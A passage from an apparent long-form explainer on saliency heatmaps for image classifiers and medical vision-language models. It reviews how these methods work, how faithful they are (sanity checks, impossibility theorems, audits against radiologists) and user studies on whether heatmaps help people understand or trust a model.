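*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, lists Grad-CAM among the most commonly used heatmap methods. Grad-CAM works on the channels of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Let Aᵏ be the grid of activations of channel k, and Z the number of cells in the grid. The program first gives each channel a weight, the average gradient of the score over the channel's cells:

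αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Finally, it enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has a grid of 13 by 13 cells, so the heatmap shows soft patches without fine detail.

A case with two channels and four cells shows what the second formula leaves out. Suppose the label is "beagle". The first channel responds to floppy ears in the top left cell and has a weight of 0.5. The second responds to snow in both cells on the right and has a weight of −0.25, because snow counts against a beagle. With a semicolon between the top and bottom rows, the weighted sum is

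0.5 × [4, 0; 0, 0] − 0.25 × [0, 4; 0, 4] = [2, −1; 0, −1]

Dropping the negative values leaves [2, 0; 0, 0], so the heatmap shows one bright patch on the ears and none of the evidence against the label.

The evidence lost from the heatmap can be as large as the evidence it shows. If the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, the ears add 2 to the score and the snow subtracts 1 in each of two cells, so the two channels together contribute nothing. Removing the snow would raise the score by 2 but leave the heatmap unchanged.

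This omission is a design choice, since a program could draw the negative cells in blue, as in the loan table that Chromik and colleagues showed their participants. The averaging in the first formula also loses information, which a second colour would not restore. If a channel raises the score in one half of the photograph and lowers it equally in the other, its average gradient is zero and it disappears from the map.

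### Dividing up the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the label's score and works backwards through the network. At each layer, the program splits the amount assigned to a unit among the units that fed it, in proportion to how much each added to that unit's total. For example, if a unit has an amount of 6 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get 4 and 2. The program repeats this until it reaches the pixels, then draws their amounts as a heatmap. Several versions of the splitting rule exist, and they treat negative contributions differently. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this method for the heatmaps that exposed the photographer's tag.

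### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

A heatmap can be faithful only if it depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in two ways.

The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in steps, starting at the output and moving towards the pixels, and recomputed the heatmap after each step. For Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, this took 17 steps. The test also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others unchanged.

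In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new images. If a heatmap for a CT scan looks the same when the network has been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

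The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, because their heatmaps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, because its heatmaps didn't change even when all the weights were random. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back, which gives crisp outlines. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

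In the integrated gradients heatmap for a photograph of a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several steps of randomisation, so a viewer might think little had changed. But the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues found that ranking the pixels by signed value soon gave an order unrelated to the original, although the rankings stayed similar if they ignored the signs, as many displays do.

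The outline survives because the method multiplies by the photograph's pixel values. Suppose three pixels have values 0, 0 and 5, the baseline is black, and the network adds up weighted pixels. With weights of 0.3, −1.2 and 0.8, the map is 0, 0 and 4. With any other weights, the first two map values would still be 0, and the third would almost certainly not be. A white digit on a black background therefore shows up on the map whether or not the network has learned to recognise digits. The same can happen with some other methods. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one version of layer-wise relevance propagation equals the gradient multiplied by the input, for networks that use the max(0, …) rule and have no added constants.

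They also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Some of the heatmaps looked very similar to it. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird under the label "bird" may think the outline is the reason for the label, when it only shows the edges of whatever was in the photograph.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned how general these results are, reporting that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. In its experiments, each image contained several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and each network was trained to name only one of them. A faithful heatmap should mark the object the network was trained to name. Guided backpropagation did this as well as the plain gradient, and its maps for the trained networks looked different from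 its maps for a random network.

This objection is a good reason not to reject a method everywhere for failing on one collection of photographs. If a photograph has a single object in the middle, a faithful map and a mere outline can look much the same, so the original test was hard to pass visibly. But on those photographs, guided backpropagation still drew the same thing for a trained network and a random one, so its pictures contained no information about the training. Passing is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since Grad-CAM passed and still leaves out the snow.

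### What an attribution cannot guarantee

People often look at a heatmap to answer a what-if question, such as whether the output would change if a watermark on an X-ray were fainter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of methods cannot guarantee an answer.

Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. For a model f and features such as pixels, completeness means that the attributions Φⱼ satisfy

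Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where E[f(X)] is the model's average output over the baseline, which may be a single image or a whole data set. Linearity concerns models that merely add up separate functions of each feature. A linear method must then give each feature the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients have both properties, and so do the Shapley values in Chromik and colleagues' loan table.

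Even with one feature, a positive attribution does not mean that more of the feature would raise the output. Let x be the brightness of a patch, where 0 is black and the present value is 1. Model A outputs x. Model B outputs 3x up to a brightness of 0.5 and 2 − x above that. Both models output 0 for a black patch and 1 for the present one, so completeness requires both attributions to be 1. But if x increases to 1.2, model A's output rises to 1.2 and model B's falls to 0.8.

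Two models can also behave identically around an input but get different attributions. A model that outputs 0.5 when the brightness x is below 0.5, and x otherwise, behaves exactly like model A around the present patch, but its attribution is only 0.5.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the viewer's task as a choice between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models for which the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each. Always choosing the first hypothesis gives 1 and 0. The theorem says that someone who sees only the attributions cannot beat this trade-off:

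specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

It depends on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the present value with straight-line segments elsewhere, as model B does. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and the attributions are correct for them.

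The theorem concerns guarantees that hold even for the worst model in the set, so it does not imply that every heatmap of a trained network misleads. Someone with other reasons to believe that a network's output never turns downwards could rule out model B and use the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined average performance. For a simple family of curves with one randomly chosen coefficient, the attribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the curves.

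They then trained ten networks on each of several real data sets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

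The image result is limited because the experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature. An auditor wants to know whether a larger region, such as a tag or a patch of fur, mattered, and the experiment did not test that. The theorem also applies to groups of features, so heatmaps are not guaranteed to be reliable for regions either, but they could still be better than chance at that scale.

The theorem does not cover every method. The plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes, because that is what it measures. Grad-CAM discards negative totals, so it is not complete, and the theorem does not show whether it is reliable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, for very simple functions of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features together. Bilodeau and colleagues do suggest a way forward, although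 *Sum-of-Parts* says they don't. They recommend deciding exactly what the question is, changing the input accordingly, and running the model many times, rather than producing a new kind of picture.

### Agreement with radiologists

In medicine, researchers often check heatmaps against regions marked by experts. This measures whether a heatmap is plausible to a doctor, not whether it is faithful to the model. The review for radiologists mentions models for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, that rely on the chest drains used to treat the condition. A radiologist would reject a faithful heatmap of such a model because it would mark the drain, but would approve an unfaithful one that marked the collapsed part of the lung. According to the review, the unfaithful heatmap is more worrying because nobody can distinguish it from a faithful one by looking.

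A low agreement score can therefore mean that either the heatmap or the model is bad. In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and others compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten conditions commonly diagnosed from chest X-rays. All seven were consistently worse than the radiologists at locating the disease, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that the team concluded such maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

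Heatmaps of newer classifiers still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' marking for 57.5% of 520 findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer type of image model. When radiologists chose the most representative point, it fell inside the marking 88.8% of the time.

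If a model detects a disease from the diseased region, its heatmaps should be more accurate for the findings it flags than for findings in general. In the same study, this was true of the convolutional network, whose accuracy on X-rays from Stanford was 68.7% for flagged findings and 54.1% for findings in general. The transformer's accuracy fell from 36.8% for findings in general to 15.1% for flagged ones. Either the transformer was using something other than the disease, or its heatmaps did not show what it was using, and the overlap with the markings is not enough to tell which.

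Results also varied widely by condition. The convolutional network's maps hit an enlarged heart in 96.4% of cases at the hospital that supplied its training data. But the heart is large and always in roughly the same place, so a map that marked the middle of the chest on every X-ray would also do well.

### Comparing a heatmap with the average patient

In 2026, researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad used this idea as a baseline. They audited MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5, four vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. Such a model divides the image into patches and gives each patch a weight, called attention, that sets how much information the model draws from it. The researchers compared heatmaps of these weights with radiologists' markings on three public collections of chest X-rays and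 an additional group of patients with pneumothorax.

MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped most with the markings, followed by those of MedGemma and the two LLaVA models. On typical cases, however, the heatmaps were no more accurate than simple anatomical templates made by averaging, according to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian news report on the audit. The models often highlighted where a disease usually occurs, whether or not the patient had it there. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed localisation that depended on the image only on cases that differed clearly from the average.

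A good overlap score is weaker evidence for a model's heatmap if a template can get one without using any X-ray. If fluid usually collects at the bottom of the lung, a template with a bright patch there will agree with most radiologists on most patients. An evaluation of mainly typical cases would therefore score the model and the template equally. Unusual cases are better evidence, and they favour two of the four models.

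The audit also shows that agreement with experts depends on how it is measured. The New Indian Express reports that two radiologists judged the heatmaps on 124 cases and rated MedGemma above MAIRA-2, the reverse of the automatic ranking. The researchers suggest that a broader patch may be more useful to a doctor who wants to see the tissue around an abnormality. They also found that the models located disease less well without diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, thinks the models may produce a diagnosis first and then use it to place the heatmap. If he is right, the marked region may be a result of the diagnosis rather than the evidence for it.

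*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), an older study that used eye-tracking data from five radiologists, suggests otherwise. After a correction for people's tendency to look at the centre, some heatmaps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. They were poor at marking the areas that radiologists look at in every X-ray, but good at marking what drew extra attention in a particular one. The study examined image classifiers rather than vision-language models, which may explain much of the difference.

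*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) supports that explanation. On 637 X-rays, 3.7% of MedGemma's attention fell inside the box around the finding, compared with 5.2% inside a random box far from it. Two classifiers trained on chest X-rays did clearly better than chance when tested against radiologists' markings, so neither the X-rays nor the measures can explain the poor result.

A heatmap also depends on the method used to draw it. MedFocus, a method described in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026), substantially outperformed earlier ones, but its maps sometimes covered the right part of the body without picking out the lesion. In one example, four models correctly answered a question about metal hardware near the left shoulder. The maps for the MedGemma models concentrated on the hardware, while those for the Gemma3 models were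 more diffuse.

### Changing the X-ray

None of these comparisons shows whether the marked region affected the answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested the more basic question of whether the image affects the answer at all. The researchers asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, changing the image but not the question. In one version, they substituted another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite.

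LLaVA-Med-7B, from the same family as one of the models in the Hyderabad audit, answered "yes" whatever X-ray it received. Always answering "yes" would score 100% on a set of questions if the disease was present in every case. A heatmap for one of these answers might happen to mark the diseased area and so score well on a test of overlap, although no X-ray in the experiment would have changed the answer. Four other systems used the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the X-ray was replaced with one that made the opposite answer correct.

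Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that radiologists had marked and, for comparison, a region of the same size elsewhere. The comparison is important because a black square is unusual in an X-ray and could change the output for that reason alone. If the output changes only when the marked region is covered, that region probably mattered. A researcher can run the same test on the region that a heatmap marks, which checks the heatmap against the model instead of against experts.

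### When a heatmap is faithful enough

The first premise holds for a heatmap if the viewer takes it to mean only what its formula measures. A plain gradient map accurately shows how the network's output responds to tiny changes in the input. An integrated gradients map accurately shows one way of dividing the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a baseline among the pixels. A Grad-CAM map roughly shows where the last convolutional layer found evidence for the label, and leaves out the evidence against it. But most viewers want to know whether the model would have given the same answer without the marked region, and none of these methods guarantees an answer to that.

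Comparing several heatmaps can at least reveal a problem. If one method marks a mass in the lung and another marks the border of the image, the review for radiologists advises against choosing the heatmap that fits clinical intuition, because that would defeat the purpose of checking the model.

An imperfect heatmap can be good enough for an auditor who then tests it on the model, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did by removing the photographer's tag. A radiologist who cannot run such a test has a much greater need for the heatmap to be faithful and is less able to tell whether it is.

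## What people learn from heatmaps

A faithful heatmap doesn't help a radiologist who misreads it or learns nothing from it, so researchers also have to test heatmaps on people. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications. The review covers only how well people performed a task, such as predicting a network's output or classifying a photograph themselves, and leaves out ratings of trust and satisfaction.

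### How often heatmaps help

In 47 of the studies, researchers compared performance with heatmaps to performance without any explanation. Of these, 26 (55.3%) found a benefit, 33 (70.2%) found no effect and 14 (29.8%) found that heatmaps made people worse at the task. The counts add up to more than 47 because a single study can have several results.

None of these figures measures how much heatmaps changed performance. Suppose a team finds that one kind of heatmap raises accuracy from 60% to 80% and another lowers it from 60% to 57%. The study counts once as a benefit and once as a harm, as if the two effects were equally large. A team that tries six kinds of heatmap also has more chances to find one that helps, or seems to help by luck, than a team that tries one. Müller warns against reading much into the percentages.

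The quality of the evidence is also uneven. Müller did not exclude studies for weak methods, and only 52.9% of the 68 reviewed reported a statistical analysis of how people performed. At least 61.8% tested laypeople, while 8.8% tested experts in the field the images came from. Müller searched for studies in February 2024, so the review does not cover later experiments.

What people had to do with the heatmaps made a large difference to the results:

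| Task | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Find a bias or bug in the model | The most consistent evidence of help |
| Learn how the model tells two similar classes apart | Help in two publications |
| Understand why the model confuses two similar classes | No help in three publications |
| Classify everyday photographs | No convincing evidence of help |
| Classify difficult images, such as bird species or medical scans | Little or no help |
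| Learn to classify difficult images, with heatmaps as feedback | Help in two publications |

### Finding a bias

The evidence that heatmaps help people is strongest for auditors. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) trained a network to distinguish wolves from huskies on photographs chosen so that it would rely on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. They then tested whether people could work this out.

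Participants went through three rounds. In each round they studied five photographs together with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs. Six groups saw heatmaps while they studied, with a different heatmap method for each group. Another group saw no heatmaps, and a control group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of each photograph and had nothing to do with the network. Nobody saw a heatmap while predicting. The network was wrong on half of the photographs, so recognising the animal did not help participants predict its answers.

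Colin and colleagues repeated the experiment with leaves and with foxes. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed the results of 723 who passed their checks. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds, for most of the groups. SmoothGrad, a variant of the plain gradient, averages the maps of several slightly noisy copies of a photograph.

| What participants saw while studying | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
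|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Maps unrelated to the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM raised the score for wolves and huskies by about 21 percentage points. SmoothGrad and a method that covers parts of the photograph also helped significantly, while the smaller gains with the other methods could be due to chance. The unrelated maps did not help at all, so people did not improve just because a coloured map made them look harder. Because the participants had to predict answers for new photographs without heatmaps, the higher scores are good evidence that they had learned something about the network.

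That bias was easy to find, though, because the network had only two possible answers and snow is easy to distinguish from a wolf. Other experiments in Müller's review had more mixed results. In two of them, by Adebayo and others, participants judged whether a model was ready for sale. People who saw heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased model, but they did not reject it outright. Heatmaps helped them judge models that relied on spurious cues, but not models with mislabelled training data or partly reset weights. With those models, people tended to ignore the heatmaps and go by the labels.

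An auditor should be careful about clearing a model just because its heatmaps look fine. When Achtibat and others asked people whether a model relied on an artefact in the images, heatmaps helped them more in recognising that it did than in recognising that it did not. The results also depended on the method. Grad-CAM helped, but people who saw integrated gradients did no better than chance.

Professional developers told interviewers that heatmaps help them form and test ideas about which features a model uses. But some tended to stop looking for other problems once they had found an apparent one in a few examples. Seeing only a few heatmaps also left them unsure whether the problem affected the whole data set and what to do about it.

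### The picture or the caption

One experiment seems to contradict the good results on bias. It used photographs of objects such as cabs and cucumbers, with the object's name printed at the bottom. A network could learn to recognise a cab from the car or from the word "cab". *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes how the researchers varied the noise in the training data to produce networks that relied on different cues, then tested each network on the object or the caption alone to find out which it used.

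In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people looked at heatmaps and judged whether the pictured object or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For cabs, the networks relied more on the car, but people thought the caption mattered more to one network and saw no difference for another.

The result probably differs from the one with the wolves because of what people had to compare. When a heatmap marks only the snow, viewers can tell what the model used without comparing anything. When it marks parts of both the car and the caption, they have to judge which has the higher total, and it is hard to compare a small bright patch with a large faint one. If a caption covers 100 pixels with a value of 0.8 each and a car covers 1,000 pixels with a value of 0.2 each, the caption looks more important, even though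 its total is 80 compared with 200 for the car.

The experiment does not show whether viewers who chose the caption misread a faithful heatmap or correctly read a heatmap that did not reflect the network. Either way, they ended up with a false belief about how the network recognised a cab.

### Where the network looked and what it saw there

In the leaf experiment, the network distinguished two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes. Colin and colleagues chose them so that laypeople would need to notice less obvious features, such as the veins or the edge of the leaf. Three of the methods helped significantly, and the best scores were about ten points above the score without heatmaps. Apparently, people could see the difference for themselves once they knew where to look.

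The fox experiment used a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the photographs were again ones it got wrong. None of the six methods helped. People who saw Grad-CAM maps, which had been the most useful in the wolf experiment, scored six points lower than people who saw no maps, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

The researchers' explanation also fits the age-estimating network, because the heatmaps showed which part of the image the network used but not which feature of that part. If the heatmap marks the ears of every fox, a participant cannot tell whether the network responds to their width, length or fur colour, so she cannot predict which fox it will classify as a kit fox.

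To test this idea, they measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked, using a program that approximates human judgements of similarity. The more alike the regions were, the less the heatmaps helped. Six methods on three tasks give 18 results, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the fox results all come from the same pair of animals, and the tasks differ in other ways too.

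Colin and colleagues also tested whether the fox heatmaps were less faithful than the others. They removed the most strongly marked pixels and found that the fox heatmaps were not noticeably worse. On the tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful to people. A method can score well by marking the right pixels, but if the marks are scattered, a person may see no pattern in them.

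### Predicting a network with many possible answers

Models with only two classes are unusually simple. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) used a network that could find 20 kinds of object, including several in the same photograph. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether the network would find a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs.

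For every photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones from the training data. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that was not there in the other three. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation beside these examples, but nobody saw a heatmap of the photograph in question. Participants received a fixed £8 plus 50 pence for each correct answer.

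People who saw heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one more correct answer out of 14. Heatmaps did not make people more confident. Seeing the network's numerical scores for its top ten labels did not significantly affect accuracy.

The 60.7% score is lower than the 71% a participant would have scored by answering "yes" every time, because the network found an animal in ten of the 14 test photographs. The test included no photographs in which the network correctly found no animal. Participants could not have known this, and the comparison between the groups is still fair because both took the same test. But the score is poor evidence that people with heatmaps understood the network well.

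Participants did particularly badly at predicting the network's mistakes. Across all participants, predictions were right for 79.4% of the photographs in which the network correctly found the animal, 46.9% of those in which it found an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% of those in which it missed one. People expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in 42.9%. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for the two kinds of mistake, 49.2% and 43.8%. These may be the scores of the people with heatmaps, since they fit that group's total. If so, heatmaps helped people almost entirely with predicting mistakes, though even with heatmaps they did no better than chance on them.

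Alqaraawi and colleagues also asked participants which features they thought the network was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features participants named were ones a heatmap could mark, such as legs or ears. Without heatmaps, the share was 54.6%, and participants more often named the background, the colours or the quality of the image. Heatmaps clearly changed what people noticed, which could be harmful when a network fails because a photograph is dark or blurred. A heatmap cannot mark darkness, for example, because darkness is not in any one place.

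Missed animals are hard to explain for another reason. If the network misses a horse because its legs are hidden behind a fence, the heatmap has no legs to mark. The researchers noticed that their heatmaps of missed animals usually showed very little. A person can easily point out that something is missing from a photograph, but a heatmap marks only the evidence that is present, so it does little to help her understand the miss.

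### Predicting Pac-Man

A game gives people another way to predict a network, because its next move is easy to check. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, tested heatmaps of a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man. Like the Atari networks described earlier, it estimates how many points each move will lead to. To measure how much an object such as a ghost matters, the program paints over it and recalculates the estimate:

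w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a)

An object's value is Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a), where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of move a on screen s, and s₀ is the same screen without the object. If the estimate is 50 with a cherry and 30 without it, the cherry has a value of 20. A ghost that lowers the estimate has a negative value. The heatmap shows each object in a shade of grey that depends on its value.

Forty people watched short clips that stopped just before a decisive move. Half then saw the last three screens, and the other half saw heatmaps of those screens. People with heatmaps predicted the next move correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for people with ordinary screens. The difference was not significant.

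In one of the ten clips, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three quarters of the people with ordinary screens expected her to go for the cherry, as a human player might. Of the people with heatmaps, 60% expected her to continue down, which she did. The heatmaps had helped them set aside their own view of the game. But in another clip, the people with ordinary screens did significantly better. The heatmaps did not identify the objects or show the maze walls, so people lost some information as well as gaining some.

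This experiment compared heatmaps with screens and didn't test the two together, so it may underestimate what the combination could do. The design also favoured heatmaps in one way, because people saw the heatmap of the decision they had to predict, which could have given away the answer. They still did no better on average.

### Making a decision with a heatmap

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested heatmaps by asking 1,058 participants to guess the ages of people in photographs. Some saw only the face, some also saw a model's estimate, and others saw the estimate with one of three kinds of heatmap.

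The sound heatmaps were made by applying integrated gradients to the model that made the estimates. They mostly marked the eyes and lines in the face. The spurious heatmaps came from a second model, trained on photographs in which older people had brighter backgrounds, so they often marked the wall behind the person as well as the face. The random heatmaps were blobs near the edge of the photograph. All three groups saw estimates from the same good model, so any difference between the groups had to come from the heatmaps.

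| What participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the heatmaps, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Face only | 10.0 | |
| Face and estimate | 8.4 | |
| With sound heatmap | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| With spurious heatmap | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| With random heatmap | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The model's estimate helped people, but adding a heatmap made no significant difference. People also did not follow the estimate significantly less when the heatmap was faulty. People with sound heatmaps had an average error of 8.0 years, slightly better than the 8.5 years of the model alone. But people who saw no heatmap and were told that the estimates came from an imperfect teammate called Pat had the same average error of 8.0 years.

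The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, but it may have missed a smaller effect from the heatmaps. The results for trust are even less certain. According to Chu and colleagues, random heatmaps could have moved people's guesses up to about a year and a half further from the estimate than no heatmap, which would be a sizeable effect. The experiment therefore shows that a bad heatmap does not reliably warn people, but it does not prove that people ignore bad heatmaps.

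The most worrying result is that people rated random blobs 4.71 out of 7, only a little lower than sound heatmaps. The rating covered both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, so a person who found the blobs easy to see might have rated them highly. But some people noticed the problem and still accepted the model's predictions. One participant wrote that the model did a poor job of recognising features, but went along with the ages it gave because they sounded mostly right.

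Müller thinks heatmaps failed here because people already knew where to look. Someone guessing an age looks at the wrinkles without help. The difficulty is turning wrinkles into a number of years, and a heatmap doesn't show how to do that. The same problem arises with many images. Most studies of difficult classification found little benefit from heatmaps, whether they tested laypeople with birds or dogs, or experts with medical scans or sonar images of mines. Two studies reported better results with everyday photographs, but they compared heatmaps with guessing or with randomly chosen parts of the image, which are easy to beat.

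Heatmaps were more useful for teaching. In two publications, people who learned to classify difficult images with heatmaps as feedback later did better in a test. The heatmaps drew their attention to features that they would not have found on their own but could recognise once they knew where to look, as with the leaves.

This evidence leaves out an important kind of task, visual search, such as a radiologist looking for a small fracture. Müller had to exclude the studies that tested heatmaps on such tasks because they did not separate the benefit of the heatmap from the benefit of the model's answer. In older research on visual inspection, which did not involve explanations of a network, people consistently found more targets when a correct mark showed them where to look. The poor results in other tasks are therefore not good evidence that heatmaps cannot help people find a fracture.

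### A sensible region and a wrong answer

People tend to infer that a model's answer is correct when a heatmap marks a region that seems relevant, even though a model can use the right region and still be wrong. The inference is natural because a model that relied on an irrelevant region, such as a wall, would have no good basis for its answer. But a network that mistakes a basset hound for a beagle probably relies on the dog's head, as does a network that identifies the breed correctly.

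How much a sensible heatmap tells a viewer depends on how often wrong answers come with one. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and that 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong answers have sensible heatmaps. Among 100 answers, 72 are right with a sensible heatmap and 17 are wrong with one. The chance that an answer with a sensible heatmap is right is then

72 / (72 + 17) = 81%

The viewer would have known almost as much without the heatmap. If only 20% of the wrong answers had sensible heatmaps, the chance that an answer with a sensible heatmap was right would be 72 / (72 + 4), or about 95%. In a 2022 study by Kim and others, heatmaps made people accept wrong answers, and Müller suggests this was because the heatmaps for right and wrong answers looked almost identical.

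Several studies in Müller's review found that heatmaps made people agree with a model more often without making them more accurate. For example, a model might answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Without heatmaps, a doctor accepts 72 of the right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes the correct choice 84 times. With heatmaps, she accepts 76 of the right answers and rejects eight of the wrong ones, so she is still correct 84 times. But she now agrees with the model 88 times instead of 80, and accepts 12 wrong answers instead of eight.

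Better heatmaps do not necessarily prevent over-reliance on a model. In one experiment, heatmaps that marked sensible regions led people to agree with the model whether or not it was right. In another, heatmaps made people agree more with the model's low-confidence answers and less with its high-confidence ones, the opposite of what a careful user should do.

Experts make such mistakes too. Sayres and others found that heatmaps improved doctors' diagnoses when patients had the disease, but also led doctors to diagnose it in healthy patients. A plausible reason is that a coloured patch makes ordinary tissue look suspicious by drawing attention to it. In chess, players tended to make the opposite error, missing important pieces that the heatmap failed to mark.

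People also misjudge which features matter. A model can use the same feature when it is right and when it is wrong, but some of the developers interviewed about heatmaps assumed that the marked features were relevant in correctly classified images and irrelevant in misclassified ones. The classifier that relied on the photographer's tag got many horse pictures right and the sports car wrong because of that tag.

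### How the drawing changes what people see

A heatmap is drawn from a grid of numbers, and the way they are displayed can change what the network seems to have used. Suppose the values are 0.9 on a dog's head, 0.5 on its body and 0.3 on the grass. If the program highlights everything above 0.4, the viewer sees the whole dog highlighted but not the grass. A threshold of 0.2 adds the grass, and a threshold of 0.6 leaves only the head.

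Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied the effect of display choices on 90 people. One group saw masks, which highlight everything above a threshold and hide the rest. Another saw contour lines, like those on a map of mountains, and a third saw ordinary heatmaps with a continuous range of colours. For each of 60 photographs, participants looked at nine versions of the same Grad-CAM map with different display settings and selected every version they thought captured the object.

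The researchers measured the real fit between a map and an object by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. If the object covers 100 cells and the map marks 80, 60 of them on the object, the fit is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5. They picked maps with an imperfect fit because people would probably agree about the obvious cases.

As the fit improved, people accepted more versions, but acceptance rose nearly twice as fast with heatmaps and contours as with masks. In one example, a viewer accepted six of nine polar bear heatmaps, while a viewer of the masks accepted three. A heatmap's fainter colours let people treat some areas as less important, whereas a mask shows every highlighted area as equally important. Contours did about as well as heatmaps but took more mental effort.

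People were also more tolerant of a map that marked too much than of one that marked too little. They accepted an average of 3.59 versions when the map spread beyond the object and 2.41 when it covered only part of the object. This preference could mislead someone judging a network. They may accept a heatmap that covers a horse, the grass and a copyright tag because it includes the horse, even though the network relies on the tag. They may also reject a heatmap that marks only the horse's ears, even if the network does recognise horses by their ears.

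Zhao and colleagues asked whether a map fits an object, not whether people understand a model, so their results concern only the first step in reading a heatmap. Müller found few studies that tested whether display choices affect performance, and the effects in them were small. In one, radiologists diagnosed fractures more accurately with finely detailed heatmaps than with broad patches, but only if they were more experienced. Less experienced radiologists were the only ones who did better with ordinary colours than with red for a fracture and blue for none. Another study found no difference between coloured heatmaps and blurring the unimportant parts of the image.

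### Reading a heatmap correctly and using it on new cases

The second premise, that people read heatmaps correctly, holds best when they only need to know which parts of the image affected the model's answer. Müller found that heatmaps helped people identify those parts. This premise often fails when people use a heatmap to decide whether the answer is right. Many take it as a sign of a correct answer when the heatmap highlights a sensible region, and this mistake is hard to notice because it does no harm as long as the model is right.

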